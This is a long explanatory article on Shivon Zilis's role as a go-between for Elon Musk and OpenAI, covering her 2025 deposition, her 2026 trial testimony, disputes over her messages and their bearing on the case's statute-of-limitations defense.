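# Shivon Zilis's deposition in Musk v. OpenAI and her role as go-between

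## The lawsuit, the witness and how her testimony became public

Shivon Zilis is a Canadian technology executive who advised the AI company OpenAI from 2016 and sat on its nonprofit board from 2020 to 2023. For much of that time she also worked for Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left it, and sued it in 2024. She acted as a go-between, carrying information between Musk and OpenAI's leaders while they argued over the organization's structure and after it changed. OpenAI's lawyers questioned her under oath in September 2025, and lawyers on both sides used her texts and emails as exhibits.

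### The case

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. The main facts of what followed are undisputed and appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Musk gave about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent, which he kept paying until September 2020. By 2017 the founders thought that building artificial general intelligence would cost more than charity could raise, and they discussed several for-profit arrangements. In September 2017 Musk told the others he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying a nonprofit.

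Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but agreed to keep donating and advising. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' earnings. OpenAI then moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and much more later.

Musk first sued in February 2024 and withdrew that case in June without explanation (Fortune, 2025). He filed the federal case, Musk v. Altman, on 5 August 2024. He chiefly accused Altman and Brockman of taking his money on the promise of an open, nonprofit laboratory while planning something else. His lawyers added antitrust, advertising and racketeering claims, and by November 2024 the case had twenty-six claims. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, split the case in two so the claims she considered central could go to trial quickly.

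In January 2026, four claims against OpenAI remained: breach of charitable trust (breaking the terms on which Musk made his gifts), fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling that decides a claim without trial because no important fact is in real dispute, and Gonzalez Rogers denied it on all four. She left one claim standing against Microsoft, for aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty.

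AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, Musk's counsel urged jurors in closing arguments on 14 May 2026 to find that OpenAI had breached its charitable trust with Microsoft's help. Neither account mentions fraud, so the two fraud claims seem to have dropped out between January and the end of the trial. On 18 May an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind the judge, found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims.

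### Zilis's posts

Zilis came to OpenAI from venture capital, where she was a partner at Bloomberg Beta, a fund backed by Bloomberg L.P., from 2012 to 2018. She met Musk through her work for OpenAI. From 2017 to 2019 she was a project director at Tesla, Musk's car company, working on its Autopilot driving software and chip design. She has also been director of operations and special projects at Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Zilis described her job from 2017 as Musk's "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI" and rejected the title of chief of staff. Zilis also confirmed under oath that she is the mother of four of Musk's children.

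Court papers are unreliable on Zilis's dates at OpenAI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes her as a former employee who was a "member" of OpenAI from March 2019 to March 2023. But the judge was summarizing the plaintiffs' allegations, and the plaintiffs had a reason to plead membership because Zilis was suing on that basis.

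A second error concerns when Zilis joined OpenAI's board, which affects how the evidence reads. In her January 2026 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers called Zilis "an OpenAI board member and Musk employee" when discussing emails from September 2017. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* also describes her as a "fellow board member" at that date. She did not join the board until 2020. When she passed messages between Musk and the other founders in 2017, she worked for Musk and advised OpenAI, but did not yet owe OpenAI the duties of a director. She did owe those duties when she sent messages as a board member from 2020 to early 2023.

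### Six months as a plaintiff

For a while Zilis was suing OpenAI herself. Musk (2024) was the only plaintiff in the original federal complaint of 5 August. She joined on 14 November, when Musk and Zilis (2024), in the *Verified First Amended Complaint*, brought claims together with Musk's AI company xAI. Zilis sued only "derivatively on behalf of OpenAI, Inc." In a derivative suit an insider goes to court in the organization's name, over harm done to the organization, because its own leaders will not. She asked for nothing on her own account. Her counts alleged that Altman and Brockman had breached their duties to the nonprofit and that Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit companies had helped them. (The same complaint has a table of Musk's payments that adds up to about $44.6 million, well above the $38 million in the later ruling.)

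On 4 March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers held that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no legal right, to bring a derivative suit. Musk and Zilis had also applied together to California's attorney general, who oversees charities, for relator status, which allows a private person to sue on the state's behalf. On 15 April, OpenAI told the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) that the attorney general had rejected the application in a decision served the day before.

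The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) dismissed the derivative counts on 1 May. Musk still had his own claims as a donor, but Zilis had none left. Three weeks later, the *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) listed only Musk and xAI as plaintiffs. His lawyers said in a footnote that they had deleted the dismissed claims and parties, and they cited an appeals court ruling that lets a plaintiff preserve a dismissed claim without pleading it again.

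Zilis was a plaintiff from 14 November 2024 to 22 May 2025, but only a witness by the time OpenAI's lawyers questioned her. Jurors could still fairly consider her time as a plaintiff, because she had put her name to a complaint accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity. The lawyers who signed the complaint represented her and Musk jointly. Musk's lawyers also represented her at trial, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who blogged from the courtroom.

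### The fight over her messages

In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. A court reporter records every word, and the session is often filmed. Lawyers use depositions to find out what a witness knows and to commit the witness to an account. Either side may then quote the transcript in filings. At trial, federal rules let a party use an opposing party's deposition for almost any purpose. Zilis, however, had become an ordinary witness who appeared in person. The main use of such a witness's deposition is impeachment, which means challenging the witness's credibility, for example by showing that earlier sworn answers differ from the testimony at trial.

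OpenAI spent the summer of 2025 trying to get documents it could use to question witnesses in depositions. By June, its lawyers were in a dispute with Musk's over Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office. OpenAI wanted Musk's counsel to accept legal papers on Birchall's behalf, but they said they had no authority to do so.

Altman's side then asked a magistrate judge to make Zilis and Birchall hand over their texts and emails within 72 hours. Both depositions were set for later that month, and OpenAI wanted a second deposition of either witness who missed the deadline. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Takes Aim at Elon Musk's Baby Mama in Legal Showdown*, citing Business Insider, reported that OpenAI's lawyers said they were pursuing Zilis because she had been "a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's co-founders", including in talks about a 2017 restructuring that would have given Musk a large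 stake.

Musk's lawyers replied that the two had already produced large quantities of texts and emails, and that neither should have to sit twice. If the rest could not be ready in time, they argued, the court should move the depositions. Particle.news' *Altman Asks Judge to Force 72-Hour Turnover of Musk Aides' Messages* adds that the magistrate did not rule at once and told both witnesses to report on their progress by that Friday. (Both outlets call him Thomas Hinton; his name is Thomas Hixson.)

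On 22 September, a federal judge found Musk's production of texts with Zilis and Birchall unreasonably slow, Swift (2025) reported in *Musk texts face close US court scrutiny after OpenAI cites 'paltry' production*. The judge ordered the three to search all the messages among them, a step Swift called rare. Parties normally agree on search terms and hand over the matching documents. That method works tolerably for business email, but badly for texts between people who talk every day and seldom name their subject.

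OpenAI (2026) later quoted the order in a separate case in Texas to argue that Musk and his companies routinely fail to preserve evidence. In that passage, the judge wrote that Musk's counsel had "not been transparent" about document productions and that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with the texts from Musk. The excerpt comes from Musk's opponent, and OpenAI's lawyers cut words on both sides of his name, so it is unclear whether the judge also meant Zilis's texts.

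OpenAI's lawyers deposed Zilis that same month. Press accounts do not name the lawyer who questioned her or give the date, so it is unclear whether she testified before or after the order to search everything. On 2 October OpenAI's lawyers were still pressing her and Musk for more documents, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025). Her questioners probably had an incomplete set of messages, so a gap in her deposition may only mean that nobody had the relevant text to show her.

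### What became public, and when

Deposition transcripts enter the court file only when a party attaches pages from them to a filing. Even then, the pages may be filed under seal, which hides all or part of them from the public. The court can later unseal them, and in this case it did so in stages.

The first notable evidence to become public was a 2018 text exchange between Musk and Zilis about his decision to leave OpenAI, which a judge unsealed around 2 October 2025. In November another batch of messages appeared as Exhibit 35 to a filing. Particle.news' *New Court Filing Shows Sam Altman Asked Shivon Zilis Whether to Praise* describes the exhibit as communications produced by Zilis's own lawyers, including a text of 9 February 2023 in which Altman asked her whether he should post something complimentary about Musk. The exhibit number applies only to that filing, because lawyers renumber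 documents each time they use them. The same email can be Exhibit 42 to a lawyer's declaration and have a different number at trial.

The largest release came in January 2026. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reported on 16 January that the court had unsealed thousands of pages the week before, including partial depositions of most of the main figures. It named Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, but not Zilis. Gonzalez Rogers also cited no Zilis deposition in the statement of facts in her ruling that month. She cited Brockman's, Birchall's and Nadella's depositions by page and line, but for Zilis she relied on emails from 2017.

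The trial made more of the case public. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued on 16 March, required counsel to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day. Jury selection began on 27 April, and from 4 May anyone could listen live, as the court's notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) announced. Zilis took the stand on 6 May, according to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). The public could therefore hear her testimony as she gave it, which had not been possible when Musk testified the week before.

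Much less of her deposition is public. None of these releases is known to have included the full transcript. The most reliable public parts are the clips that jurors saw. Field and Lopatto counted two videos played in the courtroom by the time they posted, and noted that her answers on the stand were often slightly different from her earlier ones. The rest of the deposition is known only second-hand, through passages that lawyers quoted in filings or read out in their questions, and through press reports of those passages. Lawyers choose passages that help their clients, and clips played for impeachment show where a witness's two accounts differ. The public parts would therefore not show it if most of what Zilis told OpenAI's lawyers in September 2025 matched what she told the jury in May.

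## What Zilis said in the deposition, and how it compared with her trial testimony

Zilis's account changed on at least two subjects between her deposition in September 2025 and her trial testimony in May 2026. In the deposition, she could not recall the background to a February 2018 text exchange with Musk, and she said that a phone call from Altman had led her to resign from OpenAI's board. At trial, she could explain the exchange but had forgotten the call. Reporters described these deposition answers without giving page or line numbers. Her trial testimony is the fullest public account of her early work at OpenAI, her jobs under Musk and her relationship with him, and the courtroom reports mention no conflict with the deposition on those subjects.

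### Her work for OpenAI and for Musk

Zilis told the jury that Brockman first offered her a job as OpenAI's chief operating officer, according to Local News Matters (2026), a Bay Area news site. OpenAI had no products or applications yet, and she did not think it needed someone in that role. She offered instead to advise it for ten hours a week without pay. Her later job with Musk was to find and clear bottlenecks at his companies, and she said she worked 80 to 100 hours a week.

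The accounts differ on which of Musk's companies Zilis worked for. Local News Matters lists Tesla, Neuralink and SpaceX, while CNN's report, which KRDO carried, lists Tesla, Neuralink and xAI. Both lists may be right, since she could have worked for all four at different times, but only xAI is a direct competitor of OpenAI.

In his testimony, Musk called Zilis his "chief of staff" and a senior adviser. She described her job as his "entire AI portfolio", which is hardly more neutral, because it implies that OpenAI was one of Musk's projects from 2017. At that time she was also advising OpenAI itself, and its other founders were arguing with Musk over who would control it.

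### What the board knew of the relationship

Zilis testified that she and Musk had a "one-off" romantic encounter after they met in 2016, and then became friends and colleagues. In late 2020, the year she joined OpenAI's board, he offered to be the donor if she wanted children. She had twins in 2021. She and Musk had agreed to keep his paternity confidential, and she did not tell even her father.

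The secret lasted until July 2022. By Zilis's account, which the Washington Post reported in an article of 8 May 2026 that SarkariForms republished, a Business Insider reporter phoned to say that the outlet had court filings naming Musk as the twins' father and would publish that day. She called her own father, then Altman. Local News Matters reported that she told both Altman and Brockman, but Brockman testified that he found out from the news. These accounts could both be true if she reached Altman before the article appeared and spoke to Brockman afterwards. In any case, she told OpenAI's leaders only when publication was hours away, and she had been a director throughout the twins' lives.

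Brockman said that when he brought it up, Zilis told him her relationship with Musk was platonic and that she had conceived through IVF. Some directors thought the news was grounds to remove her. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever argued for keeping her, and the board let her stay. "I really trusted her to keep the Elon and OpenAI parts separate," Brockman told the jury.

The word "platonic" may have been accurate in July 2022, since Zilis testified that she and Musk were not romantically involved when she accepted his offer. But it left out the earlier encounter, at least as Brockman recounted the conversation. By the time of the trial the relationship was romantic again, and Zilis said they lived together "when traveling and when he is in Austin". The reports do not date that change, so it is unclear whether she was still a director when it happened.

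Zilis had a conflict of interest whatever the nature of her relationship with Musk. He was attacking OpenAI and Altman on Twitter in 2022, and a director who was raising his children had a reason to care how that quarrel went. Alnoor Ebrahim, a governance expert at Tufts University, told the Washington Post that a director who is unsure whether she has a conflict should not be the one to decide. He added that it was uncertain whether OpenAI had clear policies for its board members at the time. Zilis's silence about the children's father before July 2022 counts against her. After that month the directors knew who he was and kept her on, so OpenAI can hardly complain that she hid it from them.

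### Pretrial Order No. 2

Before trial, Musk asked the judge to bar evidence about his relationship with Zilis. The request was part of his fourth motion in limine, a pretrial motion to keep evidence from the jury, which also covered his political activities, his possible use of ketamine and his attendance at the Burning Man festival in 2017. He argued that all four subjects were irrelevant and would prejudice the jury beyond repair.

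Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 13 March 2026 and ruled on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She barred questions about ketamine because the defendants could point to no other evidence in the record that Musk had used it, and she denied the rest of the motion. She called the relationship, which Musk's counsel had described as "at times" romantic, "highly relevant to Zilis's credibility and Zilis's role as a conduit".

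Zilis's credibility and the way information could have reached Musk are separate grounds. Jurors deciding whether to believe a witness need to know if she has a personal reason to favor one side. The second ground matters because people who raise children together talk without leaving a record, whereas colleagues mostly leave emails. A jury that knew Zilis only as a former OpenAI director and Musk employee would have had a poor basis for judging either matter, and it is hard to see how the judge could have excluded evidence of the relationship.

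Gonzalez Rogers warned counsel that "too much inquiry" into the relationship, or into the other topics she had allowed, might be barred under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge exclude even relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore ask about Zilis's relationship with Musk and what she had told the board, but they could not dwell on her private life for its own sake.

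After the judge's ruling, Musk's lawyers had good reason to raise the subject themselves. They called Zilis as a witness on 6 May and asked her about the relationship, the confidentiality and the July 2022 phone calls before OpenAI's lawyers questioned her.

### The texts of 16 February 2018

The exchange that caused Zilis the most trouble was Exhibit 761 at trial. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* reproduces much of it. Musk had apparently just told Altman, Brockman and Sutskever on a video call that he was leaving the board. He resigned a few days later. OpenAI (2025), in its motion for summary judgment, gave the effective date as 21 February, a day later than the judge did.

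Zilis asked Musk whether he would prefer that she "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or start pulling away. She wrote that the "trust game" was about to get tricky and that she wanted guidance on "how to do right by you".

"Close and friendly," Musk replied. He added that "we are going to actively try to move three or four people" from OpenAI to Tesla. He expected more to follow over time, but said he would not actively recruit them.

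She then wrote that Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been "visibly devastated" after Musk left the call. She said there was "some probability you could get Ilya if you wanted him", though she did not know whether Musk wanted him, and called Sutskever a very good "spiritual leader". Musk answered that OpenAI had little chance of being "a serious force" if he concentrated on AI at Tesla.

The rest of the exchange concerned Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Zilis saw a "very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and she could think of no other step as clearly good. She told Musk he underestimated his power to influence Hassabis directly or slow him in some other way. She wrote that she was not "a malicious person", but that it felt "fundamentally irresponsible" not to look for a way to slow Hassabis or change his course. Musk replied,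 "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way," and suggested they speak by phone that evening. There is no public record of what they said on that call.

Parts of this are hard to reconcile with the role of a neutral go-between. Zilis put her question only to Musk, and asked only how to do right by him. His answer paired her friendliness with a plan to hire away OpenAI's staff. Three or four people was a small share of the 99 employees on OpenAI's 2017 tax return, but how much their loss would matter depended largely on who they were. Zilis, who was still OpenAI's adviser, mentioned its chief scientist by name without being asked. She was not yet a director, but few organizations would expect an adviser to do that.

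The Hassabis passage, though, has little to do with Musk's interests against OpenAI's, because OpenAI's other founders feared DeepMind too. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that they shared his worry about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". Zilis did not spell out what slowing Hassabis would involve. In a separate list of ideas for Musk, she had suggested recruiting Hassabis, who might then "think about humanity more", so she may have meant only hiring or persuading him. At trial, when a lawyer asked whether her loyalties were divided, she said she had "an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity". The Hassabis passage is some evidence that she meant it, and also that in February 2018 she thought Musk was the person to bring about that outcome.

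### The "half-breakup" and the cross-examination

Musk's lawyers raised the exchange before OpenAI's could. Lopatto reported in *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* that Zilis tried to put it in context by saying that the founders "were going through this weird half-breakup". Local News Matters quoted the phrase as "weird halfway breakup" and linked it to the end of the founders' talks in 2018, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever stayed with the nonprofit but did not give up on a for-profit company.

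This explanation is partly plausible, because Musk kept supporting OpenAI after he left the board. If he and OpenAI had only partly separated, someone who worked with both had reason to ask where she should stand, and a donor might reasonably expect news of what he was funding. The explanation accounts less well for the remark about doing right by Musk, and it doesn't account for the suggestion about Sutskever at all.

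Sarah Eddy of the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz cross-examined Zilis for OpenAI and used the deposition to challenge her credibility. When asking about the February 2018 texts, Eddy showed that Zilis had not remembered this in September.

Reporters from the same outlet describe the gap differently. Lopatto wrote that Zilis had not recalled the half-breakup in her deposition. Field wrote in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog written with Robertson and Lopatto, that Zilis now recalled "certain messages" she had earlier said she did not. Rereading the texts could help a witness who had forgotten them much more than one who had forgotten only the reason for them.

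Zilis said she had by then reviewed the documents many times. Eddy replied that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered. Musk's lawyers objected, and Gonzalez Rogers sustained the objection. The ruling applied only to Eddy's remark, which was not evidence, so jurors could still weigh the difference between Zilis's two answers.

Eddy had apparently contrasted Zilis's two accounts on other subjects before she made this remark. Judging by the order of the blog's posts, the court had already watched the two deposition clips when Eddy reached the founders' emails of 2017. The bloggers did not record what those clips covered. Lopatto noted several times when Zilis remembered something at trial that she had not remembered before, and observed that the new memories tended to help Musk. Local News Matters was more guarded, reporting that Eddy used the transcript where she thought the answers differed.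 Zilis stayed composed throughout and generally accepted what the documents showed, while offering to "put them in context". Lopatto thought she handled cross-examination better than any witness before her, but did not find her truthful.

In the deposition, Zilis said she had resigned from the board in early 2023 "because I picked up a call from Sam". Altman told her he had heard that Musk was "starting a competitive venture", and she answered that if that was true, "this is the time to resign". Lopatto reported that at trial Zilis no longer remembered the call.

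OpenAI's lawyers had texts that Zilis sent to a friend on 25 February 2023, in which she wrote "Have to resign OpenAI board btw" and explained that Musk's effort had "become well-known". The texts support the reason she gave in the deposition. They are harder to reconcile with the words "if that's true", which suggest that Altman was telling her something new, because someone who writes that a project has become well known usually knew about it earlier. But she may have sent the texts just after speaking to Altman and meant only that he and others had found out. Lopatto did not believe that Zilis could have been unaware of xAI, given how much time Musk spent with her and the children, which is a reasonable inference but not one the texts prove.

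### Why a memory might improve

An innocent explanation for the change in Zilis's testimony is that preparing for trial reminded her of a text exchange she had forgotten. When she was deposed in September 2025, the exchange was more than seven years old and came from a period when, by her account, she worked most of her waking hours. Lawyers routinely tell witnesses not to guess in a deposition, and "I don't recall" is the safe answer to a question about an old message. By May 2026 she had spent months with the documents. She had probably also seen more of them, because OpenAI was still pressing for her messages in October 2025. Witnesses are expected to prepare, and reading the messages on either side of a forgotten text is an ordinary way to remember what it was about.

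The changes in her testimony favored Musk, which counts against that explanation. If rereading had refreshed her memory, it should have brought back unhelpful things as well as helpful ones. Yet when Eddy showed her a later text to Musk about Microsoft's investment, which OpenAI wanted in evidence to prove what he knew, she still could not remember sending it. She also had reasons to want Musk to win: he was her partner, she had sued OpenAI alongside him, and his lawyers represented her. The timing also hurt OpenAI. As far as the reports show, its lawyers first heard the half-breakup explanation when she was already in front of the jury. Had she given it at the deposition, they could have questioned her at length about who else had seen it that way and which messages supported it.

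Neither explanation fits the forgotten phone call well. A call leaves no transcript, so a witness who relied on documents might well forget it while recalling other things. But Zilis had described this call under oath only eight months earlier, in enough detail to quote both sides, and she could have reviewed the deposition transcript.

Zilis may also have been sincere but unreliable. Documents could remind her that Musk was leaving the board while still giving money, which "half-breakup" describes fairly. But she could not learn from them what she had been thinking when she asked him whether to stay close. Someone who repeatedly reads an embarrassing old message, knowing she will have to explain it in public, can come to believe an explanation without remembering anything. That seems at least as likely as a lie, and it would make her account of her motives weak evidence even if she gave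 it honestly.

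## OpenAI's case: she kept Musk informed

OpenAI's lawyers used Zilis's messages to argue that she had served Musk's interests inside OpenAI, and that he had learned of the for-profit plans through her so early that his 2024 lawsuit came too late. Oregon Public Broadcasting's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that the lawyers pointed to messages that appeared to show Musk poaching staff and then, after he left, hearing of OpenAI's decisions from Zilis. Her loyalty mattered mainly to whether jurors should believe her, but Musk's early knowledge of the plans could end the case by itself. Some of the most damaging evidence about her loyalty dates from 2023, too late to help prove that Musk missed the deadline to sue.

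### Her reports after Musk left the board

In February 2018 Musk told Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI, and she kept sending him news of it. On 23 April, two months after he resigned, she emailed him that its first funding round would probably be "largely Reid money, potentially some corporates". Reid was Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder. The Verge's list of trial exhibits shows that she also named Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, as the likely successor to Musk's board seat. She offered to spend more of her time on "OpenAI oversight" if Musk wanted.

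"Oversight" is an awkward word for her, because Musk no longer held any office at OpenAI and she worked for him. But he was still paying OpenAI's rent and had agreed to keep advising it. A large donor may reasonably have someone monitor what he funds. The offer of more hours also suggests that she was spending few hours there at the time, which would be odd for a planted informant.

In July 2018 Zilis sent Musk news of another planned funding round, along with gossip about DeepMind. She had heard that colleagues of Demis Hassabis were meeting in a London coffee shop without their phones because they feared he was spying on their messages. She named Altman as one of her two sources. Altman knew she worked for Musk and was evidently comfortable talking to her about more than OpenAI's business.

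On 31 August Altman emailed Musk the term sheet for OpenAI LP, a summary of what investors would be offered. Zilis forwarded the email to Birchall at Musk's family office. The term sheet opened with a warning that investors should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", but Birchall called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought it would be hard to present as a noble cause. His reply is useful to OpenAI because it shows how an experienced reader in Musk's office understood the document, though it does not show that he told Musk.

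Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement on 6 March 2019, copying Zilis and another Musk aide, Sam Teller. When Musk did not answer, Zilis followed up, pointing to the passage that said he had left the board and was not involved with OpenAI LP. This was ordinary work for a go-between, since Altman wanted the wording approved and Musk wanted people to know that he had no part in the company. On 11 March, after press coverage of the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

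Zilis did not remember texting Musk about Microsoft's investment, but this did OpenAI little harm because the important fact was that Musk had received the text. Microsoft invested in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The text could help OpenAI's statute of limitations defense only if Zilis meant one of the first two investments, because news of the third would have reached Musk too late to matter.

Eddy also used recruiting to attack Zilis's loyalty. Local News Matters reported that Eddy questioned her about emails in which Musk considered hiring several OpenAI employees for Tesla. Eddy wanted to show that he had been planning a rival laboratory there. Musk had recruited from OpenAI before. In June 2017, while still its co-chair, he hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy for Tesla and wrote that "the OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me". That October he told a co-founder of Neuralink to feel free to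 approach OpenAI's staff. He did not need Zilis's help to recruit, though she could tell him who might be willing to leave.

Musk testified that Zilis shared nothing sensitive with him without authority. The exhibits partly support him, because Altman was sending him much of the same information and more. In November 2018 Musk told Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve, that he got "verbal and email updates every few weeks from Sam Altman". But this rebuts only the charge of disloyalty. Even if OpenAI's leaders had approved what Zilis passed on, Musk still received it, and the limitations defense depended on when he did.

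### Her votes and her departure

Zilis joined the board in 2020 at Altman's invitation. She told the jury that from then on she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk. When a lawyer asked whether her job as a director had included funneling information to Musk, she said, "Certainly not," Luciano-Adams reported.

Little public evidence contradicts her. OPB called her a "then-board member" when it described the messages that kept Musk informed, but her reports to him with known dates are from 2018 and 2019, before she was a director. The Verge's list contains no message from her to Musk while she was on the board, but it ends on 1 May, five days before she testified, and exhibits released later could include one.

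Zilis's vote for Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI is better evidence of her independence than her own denial. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion and gained wider rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Musk says this was the deal in which the other founders "stole the charity". Three months earlier he had complained to Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, calling it "a bait and switch". A director acting on his instructions would have had good reason to oppose the deal or abstain.

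The vote still hurt Musk at trial, and Eddy made sure the jury heard about it. Someone close to him had considered the agreement as a director and approved it, before joining his lawsuit. (Zilis was also a director in March 2021, when Microsoft invested $2 billion, but the trial report describes only her 2023 vote.)

Zilis told jurors that she had come to doubt Altman's candor. She cited a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. She called the idea "super out of left field" and a large bet on unproven technology. But both men had disclosed their interest and took no part in the vote, so her objection was mostly to their judgment, and it does not explain why she approved the Microsoft deal. OpenAI's lawyers also put in evidence a text she sent Altman on the day the board fired him in November 2023, saying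 she hoped he was OK.

Zilis's texts about having to resign came weeks after Microsoft's investment. Musk founded xAI as a for-profit company that year, five years after leaving OpenAI's board, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) noted. If Zilis already knew of his plans when she voted in January on OpenAI's most important partnership, the other directors should have been told that the father of her children was preparing to compete with OpenAI. The public evidence does not show when she found out.

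### Why August 2021 mattered

A statute of limitations is a legal deadline for suing. In California, a fraud claim must be filed within three years of when the victim discovers the fraud or has inquiry notice, meaning enough information to suspect a wrong and look into it. Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so his fraud claim was late if he knew of the alleged fraud, or should have suspected it, before August 2021. If the draft announcement of March 2019 had been enough to put him on notice, the deadline would have been March 2022, more than two years before he sued.

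The fraud claims were no longer in the case when the jury deliberated, but the remaining claims had similar deadlines. The American Bazaar, a news site, gives three cut-off dates. The first, 5 August 2021, is three years before Musk sued and fits the charitable trust claim. The second, 5 August 2022, reflects the two-year limit for unjust enrichment. The third, 14 November 2021, applied to the claim against Microsoft and is three years before Musk and Zilis filed the amended complaint.

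The published messages show what Musk could have learned from Zilis and what Altman sent him directly.

| Date | From Zilis | From Altman to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Email to Musk on the first funding round | |
| July 2018 | Email to Musk on a planned round | |
| August 2018 | Term sheet, forwarded to Birchall | Term sheet for OpenAI LP |
| March 2019 | Follow-up on the draft announcement | Draft announcement, then a reminder by text |
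| April 2019 | | Request to talk about Microsoft's investment |
| October 2020 | | Texts about Microsoft's GPT-3 license and its next investment |
| October 2022 | | Defense of the capped-profit structure |

Every row except the last is dated before August 2021. Zilis's two 2018 emails came before the term sheet, so they could have put Musk on notice earliest. Investors in a funding round normally expect a return, so by April 2018 he had reason to ask what OpenAI was going to offer them. After August 2018, however, Altman's own messages gave him at least as much information as hers did. OpenAI could have left Zilis out of the timeline and still shown that Musk received the plan for a for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and its announcement in 2019.

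Musk argued that these disclosures were partial. He said OpenAI changed gradually and that he did not discover the full extent of the change until 2023, when it announced the $10 billion deal. He called its public statements "bare bones" and the cap on investors' profits, which was above $250 billion, "illusory". In January 2026 the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk either the details of the cap or how much OpenAI had moved into the subsidiary. None of the Zilis messages described in the exhibit list provides that evidence or shows that she told him herself. As a director she was well placed to learn both facts, but that does not show she passed them on.

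OpenAI's lawyers relied on a California appeal ruling, *Vera v. REL-BC*, under which the time limit for suing starts once a plaintiff learns facts that should raise suspicion and lead to an investigation. They therefore did not need to prove that Musk knew everything. Musk was unusually well placed to investigate, because one of his employees had offered to oversee OpenAI for him and OpenAI's chief executive was writing to him regularly. In May 2023, he arranged for his lawyer Alex Spiro to visit OpenAI's offices and read documents about its structure and Microsoft's rights. It is hard to see why he could not have asked for the same in 2019.

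Eddy also took Zilis through documents showing that Musk knew about the for-profit subsidiary and considered investing in it. He declined but said he was "supportive in spirit". That phrase damages his case more than anything Zilis is known to have told him, because it shows he understood there was a for-profit company to invest in and did not object. His best reply is that he could hardly have objected in 2019 to a deal that Microsoft and OpenAI made in 2023. The outcome depended heavily on whether jurors saw that deal as a new wrong or as a continuation of a plan he had known about for years.

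### What OpenAI's filings said about her

California law can treat a person as knowing what their agent learns while doing their business. OpenAI might have used this rule to argue that Musk knew whatever Zilis knew, but its public filing for summary judgment does not make that argument.

In its motion, filed on 17 October 2025, OpenAI argued that Musk himself knew by 2019 the main terms of the change he was suing over. It cited paragraphs 54 to 59 of a separate statement of facts. Redactions hide much of the surrounding argument, so some of those paragraphs may concern messages from Zilis. The visible text relies on the draft announcement that Altman sent and on Musk's reply.

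In the only visible passage that names her, OpenAI's lawyers play down her role. Musk's fraud claim rested partly on assurances about the nonprofit that she had relayed to him in September 2017, and the lawyers called these a "second-hand report" that was "filtered through Shivon Zilis". This may explain why they did not call her his agent. If what she heard counted as heard by Musk, the founders had in effect given him those assurances themselves. Calling her his agent would also have been awkward for her years on the board, since OpenAI could hardly say that one of its directors should have passed its confidential business to Musk.

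In her January 2026 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers wrote, "Those close to Musk received intel on OpenAI's plans." She cited exhibits 60 and 63 to 66 to a declaration by David Wiener, one of OpenAI's lawyers. The sentence appears in her account of the undisputed facts and does not name Zilis.

Only one of those five exhibits, exhibit 66, can be firmly identified from the ruling and the motion. It is the draft announcement of March 2019, which Altman wrote and sent to Musk. The judge may have counted it as intelligence for people close to Musk because Altman copied Zilis and Teller. The other four are probably from 2018 and early 2019, because the identified exhibits around them run in date order from February 2018 to July 2019. Zilis's emails of April and July 2018 could be exhibit 60, and her message to Birchall could be one of exhibits 63 to 65. These matches are guesses from the numbering, and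 Teller or Birchall could have written or received any of the four exhibits.

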